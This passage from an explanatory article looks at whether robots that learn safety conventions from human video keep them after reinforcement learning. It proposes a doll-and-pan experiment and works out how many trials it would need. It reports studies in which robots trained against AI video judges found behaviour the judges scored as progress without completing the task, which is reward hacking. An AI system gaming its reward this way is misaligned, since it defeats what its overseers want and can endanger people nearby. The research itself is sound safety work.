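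But 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no safety cost and almost no reward for driving, compared with 5.2% without it. The cars may have crashed less partly because they drove less. In the easiest traffic, catastrophic episodes rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and in medium traffic there was no clear change. Results from repeated training runs with the same settings differed by about seven or eight percentage points, so even the estimate of the improvement in hard traffic is imprecise.

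Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP's scores could predict a crash. In a separate racing simulator, none of the scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision. A convention like keeping soup away from a child is useful because it prevents accidents, and a safety signal that doesn't change until the soup spills comes too late to prevent that spill.

### When the reward itself is wrong

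Developers increasingly use AI models to judge whether a robot is making progress, which gives the robot another way to earn reward without doing what people want. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested several such judges on 40 tasks. The robots began with random movements and learned only from the judge's scores. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the robots often found behaviour that the judge scored as progress but that didn't complete the task.

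The team's own judge, SOLE-R1, watches the video and reasons about what has changed since the previous moment. Robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for robots trained with GPT-5 as the judge. SOLE-R1 was also harder to fool. But when Schroeder and colleagues trained a version only on expert demonstrations, it scored scenes too highly if they merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited its mistakes much more.

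This is a warning about rewards learned only from videos of careful people. Schroeder and colleagues also trained the full version on worse behaviour, including real videos with short sections reversed so that the robot seemed to undo its work. Reversing a video of someone carrying a pan of soup around a child would help the reward model recognise lost progress, but it would still not show the model an example of the pan passing over the child.

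The judges also tended to miss brief events and misread partly hidden objects. For example, they might miss a pan that is above a child's head for less than a second, possibly behind the robot's arm. Schroeder and colleagues write that SOLE-R1 can't replace safety mechanisms and that physical robots need external constraints and monitoring.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

No experiment appears to have trained a robot on human video, measured how well it followed a safety convention, applied RL on a physical robot and then repeated the measurement. The closest studies each cover only some of these steps.

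| Study | What the policy learned from first | Where RL took place | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleVLA-RL* | Robot demonstrations | Simulation | Success |
| Amin and colleagues | Robot demonstrations | Physical robots | Success and successful attempts per hour |
| Chen and colleagues | Human video, then some robot demonstrations | Physical robots | Success |
| *ShieldVLA* | Various, including shortest paths | Simulation | Success and safety cost |

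The experiment could use a child-sized doll and a pan of cold water. Researchers would film one group of people carrying the pan around the doll wherever it sat, and another group taking the shortest route, even if it passed over the doll. Both groups would also carry the pan past an empty chair. They would then train one set of robots on each group's videos. Both sets would also train on the same teleoperated demonstrations, recorded with no doll in the room, so any difference in how the robots treated the doll would have to come from the human videos.

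Before RL, the researchers would run the doll test described earlier, which measures how close the pan comes to the doll in different positions. If the robots that had learned from careful people kept the pan no further from the doll than the other robots did, there would be no convention for RL to preserve.

If they did keep further away, the researchers would divide them into groups and give each a different kind of further training:

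- One group would practise with a reward for success alone.
- Another would practise with a reward for success and speed.
- A third would have the same reward for success and speed, plus a penalty for passing the pan over the doll.
- A fourth would have no RL, only more supervised training on the robot demonstrations.

Some robots in each group should train with the doll present and others without it. If the detour disappeared only when the reward favoured speed, the likely reason would be the extra time it took. If it also disappeared in robots that had practised without the doll, the researchers would know that practice in an empty kitchen can affect how a robot behaves around people.

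Afterwards, all the robots would repeat the original tests. The researchers should record success and speed as well as distance from the doll, because a robot could avoid endangering anyone by leaving the soup on the stove. They should also train several robots in each group, since identical training can produce different results.

The tests would need many more trips than robot studies usually include. Suppose RL increased the share of trips on which the pan passed over the doll from 1% to 7%. Researchers who ran 15 trips after RL, the number of trials per task that Chen and colleagues used, would have about a one in three chance of seeing no violation. They would need about 170 trips before RL and 170 after it to detect the increase reliably. Chen and colleagues' robots needed only 40 practice attempts per task, so testing the convention would probably take much longer than the practice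 that might remove it.
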